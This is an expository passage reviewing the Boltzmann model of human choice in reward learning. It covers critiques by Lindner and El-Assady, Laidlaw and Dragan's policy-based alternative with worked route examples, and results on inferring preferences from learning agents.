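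Lindner and El-Assady (2022) say in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that researchers use simple human models mainly because they make learning more tractable. They offer no data on researchers' motives, but they are critics of the Boltzmann model, and the mathematics supports their explanation.

**The Boltzmann model has one parameter.** This is convenient, but a model with a constant error rate also has one, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why the Boltzmann model became more popular.

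The Boltzmann model covers many kinds of feedback, which may help to explain why researchers have kept it. To replace it, they would have to find a new rule for every kind of feedback or another rule that covers them all. This breadth doesn't explain the model's rise, because the twelve works from 2007 to 2018 that Ghosal and colleagues list as using the model were all published before Jeon and colleagues' general framework.

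Several theories lead to the Boltzmann, or softmax, formula. Ziebart and colleagues started from one of them, the principle of maximum entropy. But Pitis says that reinforcement learning researchers largely adopted softmax without a normative justification, and that they rarely cite the foundational results from economics and information theory. Most of them probably took the derivations as reassurance about a formula they were already using.

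Early papers and code plausibly set the habit of using the Boltzmann model, because copying a standard loss function takes less work than defending a new one. The evidence is only indirect, and some of it counts against this explanation. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, and engineers who simply copied their influential paper would have kept that assumption. The standard loss for chatbots leaves it out, so engineers seem to have preferred the simplest version. A better test would trace which projects took their loss function from earlier code.

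### People differ, and they change

Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of human feedback should be *personal*, *contextual* and *dynamic*. A conscientious person and a careless one may judge a robot differently, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to evaluate it. A doctor may check information from an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. People also learn, get tired and lose motivation during a session.

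They give partial credit to B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated labellers make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw most recently. But they object that its designers did not base these faults on research into cognitive biases or on human data.

Their paper sets out 18 research questions and reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how much a learner loses by ignoring these differences. The psychological experiments described earlier support the premise, since fitted values of β varied between tasks and fell within minutes when exploring became more useful. A learner could handle some of these differences by letting β vary with the person, the situation and the time, but that wouldn't be enough for systematic mistakes like those in the Linda problem.

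### Errors that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan focus on a different assumption of the Boltzmann model, that a person's past choices don't help to predict her next one if the learner already knows her reward. In their example, someone can walk to work by three routes worth 4, 5 and 1 to her, and takes the first route four days in a row. The model still gives a 72% probability that she will take the second route on day five.

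They propose that a person in effect chooses a *policy*, a rule for how to act in every state, and then keeps to it. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is its average total reward. Policies with higher average reward are more likely at first, but each observed action raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it. After four days on the first route, this model gives that route a 73% chance on day five.

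There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a few random numbers as input. Each setting of the random numbers produces a different policy, such as always passing an obstacle on the right. The program then identifies which settings match the person's observed behaviour.

In *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the new model predicted real players far more accurately than the Boltzmann model did, and about as well as a program trained on much more data to imitate people. In some environments, the Boltzmann model did no better than a random baseline. The new model needed just one episode of under three minutes to adapt to a player. A program that used it was also a better teammate than one that used the Boltzmann model, but the partner in that test was a simulated human.

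Consistent errors are particularly harmful to a learner that doesn't know the reward. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 and compares the walker's true rewards with a version that swaps the first two routes. If it treats the four days as independent choices, it favours the wrong rewards by 55 to 1. But if she chose a route once and then followed it out of habit, the four days are really one choice, and the evidence favours the wrong rewards by only 2.7 to 1. After a hundred days, the evidence is still 2.7 to 1, but a learner that assumes independence is practically certain that the wrong rewards are correct.

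In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a Boltzmann learner with a fitted β often found a reward good enough to act on, even when the simulated people had systematic biases. So Laidlaw and Dragan go too far when they conclude in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. They expect their own model to infer rewards better, but they leave testing this to future work.

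### Learning a replacement from data

One alternative is to have a program learn how people make mistakes. Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan investigated this in 2019, and Lindner and El-Assady describe the results as mixed.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner cannot infer both a person's biases and her wishes from behaviour alone, which explains part of the difficulty. The learner needs extra information, such as tasks where the person's wishes are already known, and this requirement raises the same problem as calibrating β.

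Another option is to imitate what people do without modelling their rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that this requires a lot of data, and that what the program learns may not carry over to a new environment. Models based on rewards can work with less data and tend to transfer better, which is a strong practical defence of the Boltzmann model. A robot that uses such a model and has watched someone in one kitchen can make at least a reasonable guess about what she will do in another.

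### Where the model stands now

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from the Boltzmann formula. Van der Laan et al. assume it throughout. Many attempts to improve on the model, including those by Liu et al. and Horter et al., keep the formula and change only β.

Some researchers have replaced part of the model, as in identity preference optimisation and Yamasaki's isotonic curve. Training chatbots on answers that a program can check uses no model of human choice.

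*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows what a researcher may lose by dropping the formula. It considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. One of its models assumes only that the person has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is the one she chose last. But the paper proves that no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that option is. Someone who values two films at 1 and 0 may end up behaving like someone who values them at 1 and 0.9, because both eventually watch the first film nearly every time.

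The paper's other model assumes that she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that gradually approach her true rewards. She then keeps making mistakes at a rate that depends on how much reward she loses by making them. If the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, it can work out the size of each reward from how often she picks each option. A researcher who gives up the Boltzmann assumption therefore needs another source of information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another.
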